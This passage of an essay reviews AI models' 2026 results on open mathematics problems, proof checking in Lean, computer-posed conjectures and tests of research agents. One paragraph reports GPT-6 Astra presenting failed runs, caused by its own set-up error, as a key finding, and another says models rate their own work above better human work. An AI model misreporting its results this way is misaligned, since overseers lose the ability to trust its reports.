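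These results refute the claim that language models can only recombine answers they have already seen, because nobody had an answer to these problems. A weaker claim is that models only recombine known *techniques*. Epoch AI took roughly this view before the autumn results, but added that models often used the techniques in creative and unexpected ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems he considers as far apart as possible. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. If so, reusing techniques does not set the models apart from most human mathematicians.

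The proofs also illustrate how a proposer can make something findable. Printing every possible proof in order of length would eventually produce them too, but far too late to be useful. The unit distance problem had stayed open for 80 years. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the 372 results took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

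According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says its model produced almost all the results with a single agent and a single prompt. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system, typically needed thousands of samples and an evaluator that someone had written for the problem.

Mathematics also has an unusually good evaluator. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean. Readers can check the others step by step, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Some counterexamples are even easier to check. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* mentions Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map that passes a certain test can be reversed.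 To refute it, one only has to calculate that a map passes the test and sends two different points to the same place.

### Solving problems and posing them

People had posed all of these problems. For a famous open problem, generations of mathematicians have also judged that the answer matters, ruled out easy approaches and worked out special cases. The AlphaEvolve experiments showed that even a small hint can help a lot, and the literature on a famous problem contains many hints.

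The supply of such problems is limited, at least for a while. If problems on djbinder's list kept being resolved at the same pace, the remaining 68 would last about 13 more months, although they are probably harder on average. After that, mathematics would depend even more on someone asking good new questions.

Writing a long proof already requires a model to pose problems, because it has to guess which intermediate statements would help and then try to prove them. Many of these statements are new. This is a real form of invention, and models now seem to be good at it. But it is easier than posing problems in a new field, where there is no final theorem to test whether an intermediate statement is useful.

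dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, counts coming up with ideas for theorems as part of doing mathematics, alongside proving them and writing them up clearly. The post estimates that AI makes its author about 50% more productive, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. AI is good at some of the steps and still bad at others, so the slow ones limit the whole.

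An older example of a computer generating a fruitful question is Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s. It proposed inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between the points of a connected graph never exceeds its *independence number*, the size of the largest set of points no two of which are joined by a line. In a chain of four points, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and other leading mathematicians also worked on Graffiti's conjectures.

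Later versions of Graffiti used a simple test of interest, keeping a conjecture only if it held for every graph in the program's memory and gave a tighter bound than every earlier conjecture for at least one of those graphs. A formula can therefore be useful for judging interest in a narrow field. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties that the program could compare, and people decided which conjectures deserved a proof.

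None of the 2026 proofs described above began with a question that a model had posed. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment that tests more closely whether models can pose their own questions. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, which shared a server for their papers, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People provided the research topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

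The agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 corrected claims of their own in public before their papers appeared. But according to Maier, the agents produced few new ideas. Most experiments were on language models of at most 14 billion parameters, and people supplied the topics, so the agents may have had limited opportunity to find something surprising. Even so, they had many chances across 936 studies to raise a question that others would want to pursue.

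### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own daily work, which includes planning research projects and analysing data. Its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%.

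On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a judge of interest. If a model proposes the ideas and a similar model judges them, the archive could fill with work that only the models rate highly.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person would have had to notice that the interesting result came from a mistake in the set-up. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that required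 judgement.

These weaknesses may not last. The best score in that earlier round was 65%, and Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

However, a clear measure of success is not always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a new way of training language models. The test compared their results with those of a recent human-written paper they had never seen, about a technique that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in that paper, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These are early results on one technique, so they don't show that the agents would do as badly elsewhere. One difference from mathematics is that testing each idea requires an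 expensive experiment, whereas checking a proof usually takes little computing.

The reliance on first attempts may be easier to reduce. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at very different scores, each near its own early ideas, and that much more computing did not close the gap. The remedy is to periodically split the agent into several copies that keep the files but start with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the run continues from the highest-scoring copy. With the same amount of computing, this raised the average normalised score on 13 long research and engineering tasks by 66% over a single run and 44% over the best of several separate runs.

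Starting with an empty conversation seems to help an agent abandon an idea it would otherwise keep refining. But the method needs a score to decide which copy should continue, so it cannot help an agent decide which question to ask.
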